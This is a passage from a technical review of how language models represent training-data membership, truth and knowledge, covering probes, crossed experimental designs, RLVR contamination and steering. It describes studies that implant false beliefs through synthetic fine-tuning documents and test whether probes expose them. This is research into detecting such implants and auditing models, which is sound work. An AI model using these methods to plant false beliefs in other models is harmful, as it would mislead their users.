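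In the simplest version of their model, a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$ each add vectors to the residual stream. If we set all the weights to 1, the sum is

$$\zeta(x,y) = -e_x + e_{s(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y,$$

where $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, and $s(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The vectors $e$ and $u$ have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. If $y$ is correct, then $s(y)=x$ and $g(x)=y$, so everything cancels and the sum has length 0. If $y$ is wrong, all four vectors remain and the squared length is 4. The model then rescales its activations, which turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

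This suggests how a truth direction could partly separate members from non-members, even if the model had no separate record of who was in its training data. A subject that the model never trained on would contribute nothing, so only the attribute's two vectors would remain, with a squared length of 2. A true statement about a non-member would then fall between a true and a false statement about a member. Large language models may not compute truth this way, but any method that compares a statement with a stored answer would have a similar effect.

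### The content of the answer

Answer-content directions separate people by the answer to a question, such as those born in Cork from those born elsewhere. They can overlap with membership because a model gives each member that person's own answer but tends to give all non-members the same guess.

Suppose the biographies use 20 equally common birth cities and the model recalls every member's city. The researcher cuts each sentence short at "was born in" and reads the activation there. Let $c_k$ be the average activation when the model is about to name city $k$, and let $\bar c$ be the average over all 20 cities. The members' average is $\bar c$. If the model guesses London for every non-member, their average is $c_{\text{London}}$, and the difference of means is

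$$w = \bar c - c_{\text{London}}.$$

This "membership direction" lies entirely within the subspace for answer content. It could separate the groups well on new people just by tracking whether the model is about to output "London". Reading the activation at the last token of the name, before any attribute appears in the text, reduces this problem.

Reading a truth direction at the answer token makes it harder to separate truth from the identity of the answer word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied pairs of true and false sentences that differed in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without a full stop, the last token was the answer, and the truth direction had an average AUROC of 0.534 at the embedding layer of six small models, before they had computed anything. With a full stop, it was 0.500, which is chance. Leaving out the full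 stop also reduced the advantage of a full linear probe over a single truth direction from 0.094 to 0.016. According to this independent researcher's preprint, the single direction seemed to capture nearly all the information about truth partly because it was detecting which word came last.

### Crossing exposure with knowledge

Comparing members whose birthplace the model recalls with non-members about whom it knows nothing cannot separate membership from knowledge. If $m$ is again the shift from training and $f$ the shift from knowing the birthplace, the two groups have average activations of $\mu+m+f$ and $\mu$. Their difference is $m+f$ whether the researcher labels the groups "trained" and "untrained" or "known" and "unknown". The cosine between the resulting directions is therefore 1, even if $m$ and $f$ are at right angles, and collecting more data would not change this.

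A *crossed design* includes all four combinations:

| | Model knows the birthplace | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the training data | $\mu+m+f$ | $\mu+m$ |
| Sentence not in the training data | $\mu+f$ | $\mu$ |

Subtracting the bottom row from the top row now gives $m$, and subtracting the right column from the left gives $f$.

The researcher has to create these combinations deliberately. If the model correctly names the birthplace of an invented person it never trained on, it has made a lucky guess. Grouping people by whether the model answers correctly would therefore mix guesses about non-members with real recall about members.

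Two independent random assignments would solve this. The first picks half of the 2,000 people, and the training data include five differently worded sentences about each one's birthplace. Everyone else gets five sentences about their university, so names occur equally often in both groups. Each person also has an extra sentence that mentions neither fact, such as "Ilse Marrow Tandy kept the minutes at the June meeting". The second assignment decides whose extra sentence goes into the training data. After training, the researcher runs all 2,000 extra sentences through the model and reads the activation at the full stop.

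Each combination would contain about 500 people, and the two labels would be unrelated except by chance. The researcher should group people by their lottery results, because grouping them by a recall test would reintroduce other differences, such as how easy their names are to learn. A recall test is still needed to confirm that the model has learned the birthplaces.

This version tests for exposure to exact wording. To study exposure to a person, a researcher could add 20 unrelated sentences about each person selected in the second lottery and read the activations from a new question. Since every name already occurs in the training data, this would compare people with more and less exposure.

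The effects of exposure and knowledge may not be additive. If the average for trained, known cases is $\mu+m+f+g$, the membership direction is $m+g$ when the model knows the birthplace and $m$ when it does not. The extra vector $g$ can be calculated from the four averages, but not from a single membership direction.

For truth, the four combinations are true and false statements that were either in the training data or left out of it. Invented people are less useful here because the model cannot know whether a statement about one of them is true if it wasn't trained on it. In one small model, Vicidomini found that a truth direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts but 0.792 on a dataset with many obscure ones. The model could complete only 32% of a sample of facts from the second dataset. The datasets differ in other ways, but truth is probably easier to read from activations when the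 model knows the fact. Researchers can therefore start with real facts, train the model on some true and some false statements, and leave other facts out of the training data.

### Implanted falsehoods and implanted truths

Slocum and colleagues used this approach to study models they had trained on synthetic documents containing false claims. The claims ranged from invented events after the model's training cutoff to absurdities such as honeybees that break the sound barrier. In one experiment, they trained a truth probe on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 correct and incorrect answers to general multiple-choice questions. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

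A system prompt that argued for the falsehood had much the same effect, although the model had not trained on the claim. A truth direction's classification of a claim can therefore change without any change in membership. It may reflect what the model currently treats as true, or which answer the model is more likely to give. When another prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's tendency to classify the falsehood as true dropped more if the claim came from a system prompt than if it came from training. The results were also less clear for ordinary chat answers, where the probe made many errors even on the original model.

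A stricter experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes closest to varying membership and truth independently. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts, and left out another 20 facts. Each fact had true and false answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained linear probes at layer 15 to separate the true answers from the false ones on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested the probes on the remaining fact. They call these probes adversarial because their training searches for any direction that can expose the implanted falsehoods.

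The 20 implanted truths prevent a probe from succeeding just by detecting training. Consider a probe that always classifies the answer from the training documents as false:

| Facts | Answer that matches the training documents | Result of the rule "trained means false" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 implanted falsehoods | the false one | right |
| 20 implanted truths | the true one | wrong |
| 20 facts outside the training | neither | a guess |

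Over all 60 facts, this rule would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Without the implanted truths, it would be right about the 20 falsehoods and half of the 20 untrained facts, for an accuracy of 75%.

Even with this control, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. This is the strongest evidence that models represent truth separately from membership, because a direction that tracked only membership would not have separated the implanted truths from the falsehoods.

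The probes failed on all the invented events dated after the end of the training data and on three of the five dated before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear direction separates these events from genuine knowledge. However, the model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted the later invented events. The real events were also surprising, so the original model often already favoured the false version. The probes' failure on the later events is therefore weak evidence about what training does to a belief.

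Slocum and colleagues then removed the implanted truths from the probes' training data, so that the probes could use signs of synthetic training as well as truth. The probes became better at detecting the invented events from before the model's training cutoff, although two of the five still largely passed as true. They improved despite having fewer facts to learn from, which suggests that they had picked up a trace of the synthetic training. But only these five facts showed the improvement, and all the events from after the cutoff still passed as true. If the model had a strong, general membership direction, the probes should have been able to use it to detect those later events too.

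This is more surprising because the training data included no ordinary web pages, which Slocum and colleagues usually mix in but left out here to save computation. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in such text weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning, so the traces should have been relatively strong in this experiment.

Slocum and colleagues compared one of the probes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probes detected. The probe pointed away from features for conspiracy theories, false geography and impossible scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and towards features for normal or cautious choices. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected claims that the documents presented as unexpected. It could then distinguish implanted falsehoods without showing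 that the model disbelieved them. A membership direction fitted to synthetic documents could also depend on this difference in tone.

### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also change how a model retrieves facts it learned earlier. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions and answers about places, people and other entities. For each model, they made seven training sets of equal size, in which the share of questions the starting checkpoint could not answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama's accuracy on held-out questions was 33.3% after training only on questions it could already answer, and 17.8% after training only on questions it could not. The other two models had similar drops in accuracy.

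Dimakopoulos and colleagues ran the held-out questions through all the fine-tuned models and looked for sparse autoencoder features whose average activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They kept a feature only if it was among the 1,000 that changed most in all 1,000 resamples of the questions. This left 160 to 713 features for each type of trend.

The training set size was constant, so it cannot explain these changes. But when Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked for features that changed with the number of passes over the data, they found many of the same ones. Models may have a common signal for the novelty of facts and the amount of training, or both kinds of training may disturb the same mechanisms for recalling facts. Because longer training also has other effects, such as overfitting, they put more weight on the comparison between known and unknown facts.

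Adjusting individual features in the models trained only on unknown facts improved accuracy. The best adjustment raised Llama's from 17.8% to 23.8%. When the best features in the three models were adjusted, 72% to 87% of the newly correct answers were ones that the model trained on known facts also got right. Some of the lost knowledge was therefore still in the model but harder to retrieve. Two of the most effective Llama features responded to places, and questions about countries and capitals improved most. These features seem closer to answer content than to a general signal for known entities.

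These results don't measure membership, because all the activations came from questions outside the training data. If the changes affect trained and untrained questions equally, they cancel when the two are compared in one model. To connect the results to membership, Dimakopoulos and colleagues would need to run the training questions through the same models and compare their activations with those from held-out questions along the features they found.

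### Paraphrases that keep the facts

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* also separates wording from facts, by paraphrasing texts before training. The paraphrasing weakened membership tests but did not lower the models' scores for knowledge of the material. The models therefore seem to have learned the facts without the wording that the tests largely depend on.

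However, the knowledge scores may be too insensitive to reveal a loss of knowledge from the texts, because ordinary fine-tuning had raised them only slightly above the pre-trained model's. The membership signal also remained clearly above chance after full fine-tuning on paraphrases, so part of it may come from the facts, or from names and phrases that the paraphrases preserved. The tests used only the models' outputs, so a probe on activations could respond differently to paraphrasing.

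### One familiarity signal or several?

The simplest argument for a shared signal is that familiarity with a name and the ability to recall facts about it usually occur together during pre-training, so representing them separately would be of little use to the model. A single direction for familiarity or confidence could represent both, and fine-tuning on Ilse Tandy's biography could shift the representation of her name along that direction.

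Two results together provide the best evidence for this view. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known entities that worked across several kinds of name and still affected answers after chat fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that an axis separating seen from unseen people also recovered the order of training, and suggested that directions for known entities might reflect the same signal. But neither study varied exposure and recall independently, so exposure and recall could still have separate signals that usually occur together.

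The model's confidence alone does not seem to explain the training-order signal, because most of the signal remained when Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched people on how uncertain the model's outputs were. Differences in recall might still explain it.

The case for separate signals is much stronger for truth. Slocum and colleagues' probes distinguished most implanted falsehoods from truths even though the model had trained on both. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned to recall attributes within a few steps, but the linear separation of true and false sequences emerged later. A model can therefore be exposed to a fact and able to recall it before it has a linear truth direction. Fine-tuning may not repeat this order, because the model usually has such a direction already.

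The paraphrase results also favour a separate signal for wording. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments support this too, since further training on all the data mixed together erased the weak trace of exact questions but not the trace of people. It is much less clear whether exposure to a person is represented separately from the known-entity direction. These two properties are the most likely to share a direction, and experiments so far have hardly distinguished them.

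Two existing experiments could have come close to measuring the angle. Slocum and colleagues used true and false statements, both in and out of one model's training data, but they fitted their probes to truth and did not fit a separate direction to membership. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had an axis separating seen from unseen people, but did not report which facts about each person the model could still recall.

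## Does the model itself use the membership signal?

A probe has its own weights, so it can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation after the last layer has two coordinates, and the second is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. A probe on the second coordinate has an AUROC of 1. But if every token's readout vector has a zero in that position, the coordinate doesn't affect the next-token probabilities.

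The same problem arises with properties other than membership. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. A probe's success at reading a property did not mean that the model relied on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes several such studies. One concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while others concluded that probes do not always do so.

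To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Fine-tuning the model to report the signal, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, is no substitute because it changes the weights. Researchers can remove a direction, as in an erasure test. They can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

or *patch* it by replacing its activations with those from another run or another model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, removing information tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

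Steering also tests for sufficiency. If adding the membership direction to a non-member's activation makes the model respond as it would to a member, the later layers respond to that direction. But a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so the researcher should keep the added vector $\alpha w$ close to the natural difference between members and non-members. The researcher should also compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

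### A memorisation signal that recall did not need

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fitted probes to separate passages that Pythia-70M can recite, such as software licences, from paraphrases that it can't. They tested each probe on a held-out passage. When they removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer, the probe's advantage over a control comparison fell from 64 percentage points to 16. The model still recited the passages. Their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token, so a typical token lost at most 11% of its probability.

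Recall therefore did not depend on that direction at that layer. It may still depend on the wider membership signal, because part of the signal reappeared in later layers and because removing a trained probe's direction can leave other directions that contain the same information.

Rupa and Andy then fine-tuned the model to repeat a secret. The probe for naturally memorised passages did not detect it, with an accuracy of 0.500 at six of seven depths and 0.521 at the other. Probes fitted to several such secrets also failed to detect another one. These results come from a very small model, but they are a reason not to assume that a signal found for pre-training data also marks fine-tuning data.

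### Decodable and used information

Dai and colleagues avoid looking for a single membership direction. They measure how well each layer's activations predict the next token of a text, first with a linear probe and then with the model's own readout. For mathematics problems, they run the model on a problem followed by its reference solution. They pair each token $y_i$ of the solution with the activation $h_i$ at the position before it, and calculate three losses:

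- $\mathcal L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss from ignoring the activation and predicting each token from its frequency in the data.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}$ is the loss of a linear probe that predicts the next token from the activation.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{lens}}$ is the loss of the *logit lens*, which applies the model's readout to layer $\ell$ as though it were the last layer.

*Decodable information* $D$ and *used information* $U$ are the average improvements over the first of these losses:

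$$D(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{null}}-\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}\big],\qquad U(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{null}}-\mathcal L_{\text{lens}}\big].$$

Their difference, $G(\ell)=D(\ell)-U(\ell)$, is the *readout accessibility gap*. It is large when a probe predicts the next token from a layer much better than the model's readout does.

For example, take "Ilse Marrow Tandy was born in", where the next token is "Cork". If 20 birth cities are equally common, predicting from frequency gives Cork a probability of 0.05. Suppose that at some middle layer the probe gives it 0.40 and the logit lens gives it 0.10. Since a loss is a negative logarithm, this token contributes

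$$D=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}=2.08,\qquad U=\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05}=0.69,\qquad G=2.08-0.69=1.39.$$

The units are *nats*, which are based on the natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7.

$D$ and $U$ both measure information about the next token, not whether an activation contains a membership label. Both can be high for a non-member whose text is easy to predict. Membership matters only when Dai and colleagues compare members and non-members. If training raises $D$ for members, their next tokens have become easier to decode, but the model need not have a separate signal that marks the text as familiar.

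The name "used information" is also too strong. In the early layers of the starting checkpoint, $U$ was negative because activations there are not yet in a form that the readout can decode, though later layers may still use them. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's actual readout, so $U$ is just $\mathcal L_{\text{null}}$ minus the model's own loss, apart from a restriction to tokens that occur in the dataset.

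$D$, by contrast, may be too low. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues drew only 32 problems at a time, and the probe had to choose among 1,328 possible tokens. A better probe might have decoded more, so they treat $D$ as a lower bound.

### Comparing changes between members and non-members

To isolate the effect of training on the members, Dai and colleagues use a *difference-in-differences*. For each text $p$, $\Delta X_p$ is the change in $D$ or $U$ from the starting checkpoint to the trained model. With $M$ members and $N$ non-members,

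$$\text{DiD}[X]=\frac1M\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{members}}\Delta X_p-\frac1N\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{non-members}}\Delta X_p .$$

Suppose fine-tuning on the biographies has this effect on $U$:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Non-members | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Subtracting the non-members' change removes whatever the model learned about biographies in general. The result can be positive even when the model gets worse at predicting both groups. If a second round of training lowers $U$ by 0.6 for members and by 0.8 for non-members, the difference-in-differences for that round is −0.6 − (−0.8) = +0.2.

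*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already used this method, which comes from econometrics, to estimate how training on a text affects a Pythia model's ability to predict it. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if neither had been in the training data. Dai and colleagues split Olympia Math, a set of olympiad problems, randomly, which justifies this assumption. Their other main dataset came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had 120 members from a pool of problems dated 2021 to 2025 and 30 non-members. These numbers match an earlier version of the dataset, in which the members came from 2021–2024 and the non-members from 2025. The Olympia Math results are easier to interpret because the AIME problems may have been split by date.

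### Supervised fine-tuning and training that exposes membership

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Tulu2-7B, the difference-in-differences grew with the number of passes over the data for both $D$ and $U$. Both the probe and the model's readout became better at predicting members' solutions from the activations.

Dai and colleagues compared this with ADRA and ADRA+, two methods that use reinforcement learning to detect membership. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a text, samples continuations, and trains the model further by rewarding continuations that resemble the real ending. Texts the model has already trained on should become easier to reconstruct than new ones.

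Rewarding the real ending alone could simply teach the model every text. ADRA therefore compares each continuation with a pool that also contains endings from other texts, and uses the best match as the reward. ADRA+ adds an estimate $p$ of the chance that the text is a member, based on an existing test that uses the model's output probabilities. The reward is

$$r=p\,c_{\text{all}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{other}},$$

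where $c_{\text{all}}$ is the best match in the whole pool and $c_{\text{other}}$ is the best match when the pool leaves out the real ending. Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.6 to the real ending and at most 0.2 to any other. Its reward is 0.52 if $p$ is 0.8, but only 0.32 if $p$ is 0.3. On AIME, Yin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.859 for ADRA+, compared with 0.783 for Min-K%++, a test based on the least probable tokens in a text.

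When Dai and colleagues applied these methods to models that had already been through one pass of supervised fine-tuning, $U$ fell for both members and non-members, by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers, but it fell less for members. With ADRA+, the difference-in-differences for $U$ at the last layer was +0.18 nats on AIME and +0.20 on Olympia Math. $D$ showed no comparable difference. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning changes both the decodable information about members and its readout, while the reinforcement-learning methods mainly change the readout.

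ADRA+ may have created part of this effect. It gives larger rewards for reconstructing texts that already look like members, so it could preserve the model's predictions of those texts without exposing a hidden signal. Dai and colleagues found weaker effects on a set of Wikipedia pages where Min-K%++ was no better than chance, which fits this explanation, though they note that three datasets cannot establish it. Plain ADRA would be a cleaner test because it does not use an estimate of membership.

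### When the reward depends only on the final answer

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers.

Dai and colleagues simulated benchmark contamination at this stage with Qwen2-7B and MATH-500, a set of math problems. They trained the model on 64 members mixed with 576 other problems and held out 64 non-members. The model wrote 32 solutions for each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a small bonus for the right format. Training did not use the reference solutions.

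The training algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

Ignoring the format bonus, if 8 of 32 solutions are correct, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 32 are correct or all are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Dai and colleagues therefore chose members and non-members that the starting checkpoint solved in some but not all of its 32 attempts.

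They compared one and two passes of this training with the same amount of supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions. The table gives the AUROC of a membership test that uses the model's loss on those solutions.

| Model | AUROC of the loss | Change from the starting checkpoint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.491 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | +0.170 (0.102 to 0.245) |
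| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | +0.417 (0.335 to 0.508) |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | +0.002 (−0.008 to 0.013) |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | +0.003 (−0.009 to 0.016) |

RLVR did change the model. After two passes, the loss on the members' reference solutions had risen by 0.56 nats, but it had risen by nearly the same amount for non-members. In the deep layers, the difference-in-differences was +0.002 for $D$ and +0.028 for $U$, compared with +0.042 and +0.182 after supervised fine-tuning.

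Membership was easier to see in the model's answers. Before training, the model was correct on 14.1% of attempts at member problems and 13.2% of attempts at non-member problems. Afterwards, it was correct on 17.0% and 8.8%, a gap of 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). The gap widened more because accuracy fell on non-members than because it rose on members. Training on the member problems would produce the same pattern even if the model used no signal marking them as familiar, so the gap is not evidence that it used one.

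*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that this training leaves clearer traces in behaviour than in the loss. Its test measures how much training changes a model's success on a problem and the probabilities of its responses. The test reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on mathematics problems, using labelled examples from the same kind of data. It worked less well on problems that the starting checkpoint already solved consistently, which is expected because responses that all earn the same reward produce no update.

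### Looking for the same contamination in activations

A loss on the reference solution could miss a trace that is present in the activations. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for such a trace by changing the problem and measuring how the activations respond. Another model writes similar problems with different numbers, and then the researchers replace an important piece of information, such as a length, with a blank in each one. They calculate three quantities at every layer:

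- *Representation shift* is how far the blank moves the average activation. If the original problem's activation moves by $S_0$, and the shifts for the similar problems have mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, the score is $(S_0-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$. A shift of 12, when similar problems average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, scores 2.
- *Directional collapse* is the cosine between the original problem's shift and the average shift of the similar problems.
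- *Representation stability* is how much the activations vary across paraphrases of the problem with the blank, again compared with the similar problems.

LaRA standardises these quantities against known non-members and averages them over the layers. It does not need labelled members. On three public models trained with reinforcement learning, its AUROC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for Olmo. Each test used 30 members and 30 non-members, so only the result for LIMR is clearly above chance.

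The non-members in this test were problems from AIME 2026, and they seem to have been harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model for LIMR and Eurus, solved 8 of the 30 Eurus members in five attempts but 1 of the 30 non-members. For LIMR, it solved 6 members and no non-members. LaRA might therefore be detecting difficulty. Running LaRA on the base model would show whether it separates the two sets before reinforcement learning.

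Gwak and colleagues partly address this with two benchmarks in which members and non-members come from the same source. LaRA's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus. These results are better evidence that training leaves a trace, but it is unclear what the trace consists of. The detection score treats high directional collapse as a sign of membership, yet members had lower values than non-members in the effect sizes reported for LIMR.

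LaRA and $D$, the measure from Dai and colleagues, could both be right about RLVR. $D$ detects only information about the tokens of the reference solution, while LaRA measures how activations change when a number is missing. But LaRA does not intervene on the activations, so it cannot show whether the model uses the difference.

### Swapping activations between two models

Dai and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers where the effect of the reinforcement-learning membership tests appears. They ran the starting checkpoint and the trained model on the same text, then replaced one model's activations with the other's at the solution's positions in one layer. The forward direction put the trained model's activations into the starting checkpoint, and the reverse direction did the opposite.

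They then calculated how much of the original difference-in-differences in loss remained. Suppose the full effect is 0.20 nats. If forward patching gives 0.16, the forward ratio $R_{\text{fwd}}$ is 0.8. If reverse patching leaves 0.04, the reverse ratio $R_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.2. Subtracting the reverse ratio from the forward ratio gives +0.6, which would mean that most of the effect is already in the activations at that layer. A negative result would mean that the effect depends mainly on what the trained model does in later layers.

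| Layer | AIME, 95% interval for $R_{\text{fwd}}-R_{\text{rev}}$ | Olympia Math, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.410 to −0.481 | −1.201 to −0.627 |
| 20 | −3.036 to 0.594 | 0.307 to 0.931 |

The effect therefore appears between layers 8 and 20 on Olympia Math, and somewhere after layer 8 on AIME. The AIME interval at layer 20 is so wide because the full effect was close to zero, and dividing by it makes the ratios unstable.

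Dai and colleagues also checked whether decodable information had changed before the effect appeared. At layers 4 and 8, the difference-in-differences for $D$ was indistinguishable from zero in three of four cases. The exception was layer 8 on AIME, at +0.022 nats. This mostly supports their view that the training amplifies the readout of information that was already there.

Patching gives causal evidence about where the effect arises, but it replaces the whole activation, including everything the training changed there, such as any improvement in the model's knowledge of the solutions. The experiment therefore cannot show that the model uses a membership direction.

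### Steering along the membership direction

Dai and colleagues used steering to test a particular direction in a model after supervised fine-tuning. They subtracted the average activation of non-members from that of members at layer 24, added the resulting vector to the model's activations, and measured whether this made members easier to detect in 183 new pairs of texts. Adding the vector at layer 24 alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, not significantly better than without steering (p = 0.07). Adding it at each of layers 24 to 27 raised the AUROC to 0.60 (p = 0.01). When they reversed the vector, detection was at chance.

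The weak effect at one layer may be due to later layers cancelling the added vector or converting it into a different one. Only about 5% of the added component remained at the last layer, compared with 75% for random directions.

The steering direction was stable across resamples of the texts, but it may not represent membership alone. Dai and colleagues corrected for solution length in their separate membership probes, which did no better after supervised fine-tuning than before it. They describe no such correction for the steering direction, so a difference in length between members and non-members could have contributed to the direction's stability. Steering with a direction from the starting checkpoint would show how much such differences contribute.

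A higher AUROC would be only indirect evidence that the model uses the direction, even if the direction were clean. A more direct test would add the vector to activations for people outside the training data and check whether the model becomes more likely to name their birthplaces. The four-layer result suggests that the model's later computation responds to something in this direction, but only modestly.

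For the reinforcement-learning methods, Dai and colleagues found no stable direction that they could use for steering. Training did move activations along one main direction, which accounted for 78% to 95% of the variance in the changes. But members and non-members moved along it in much the same way, so it reflects the training in general rather than membership.
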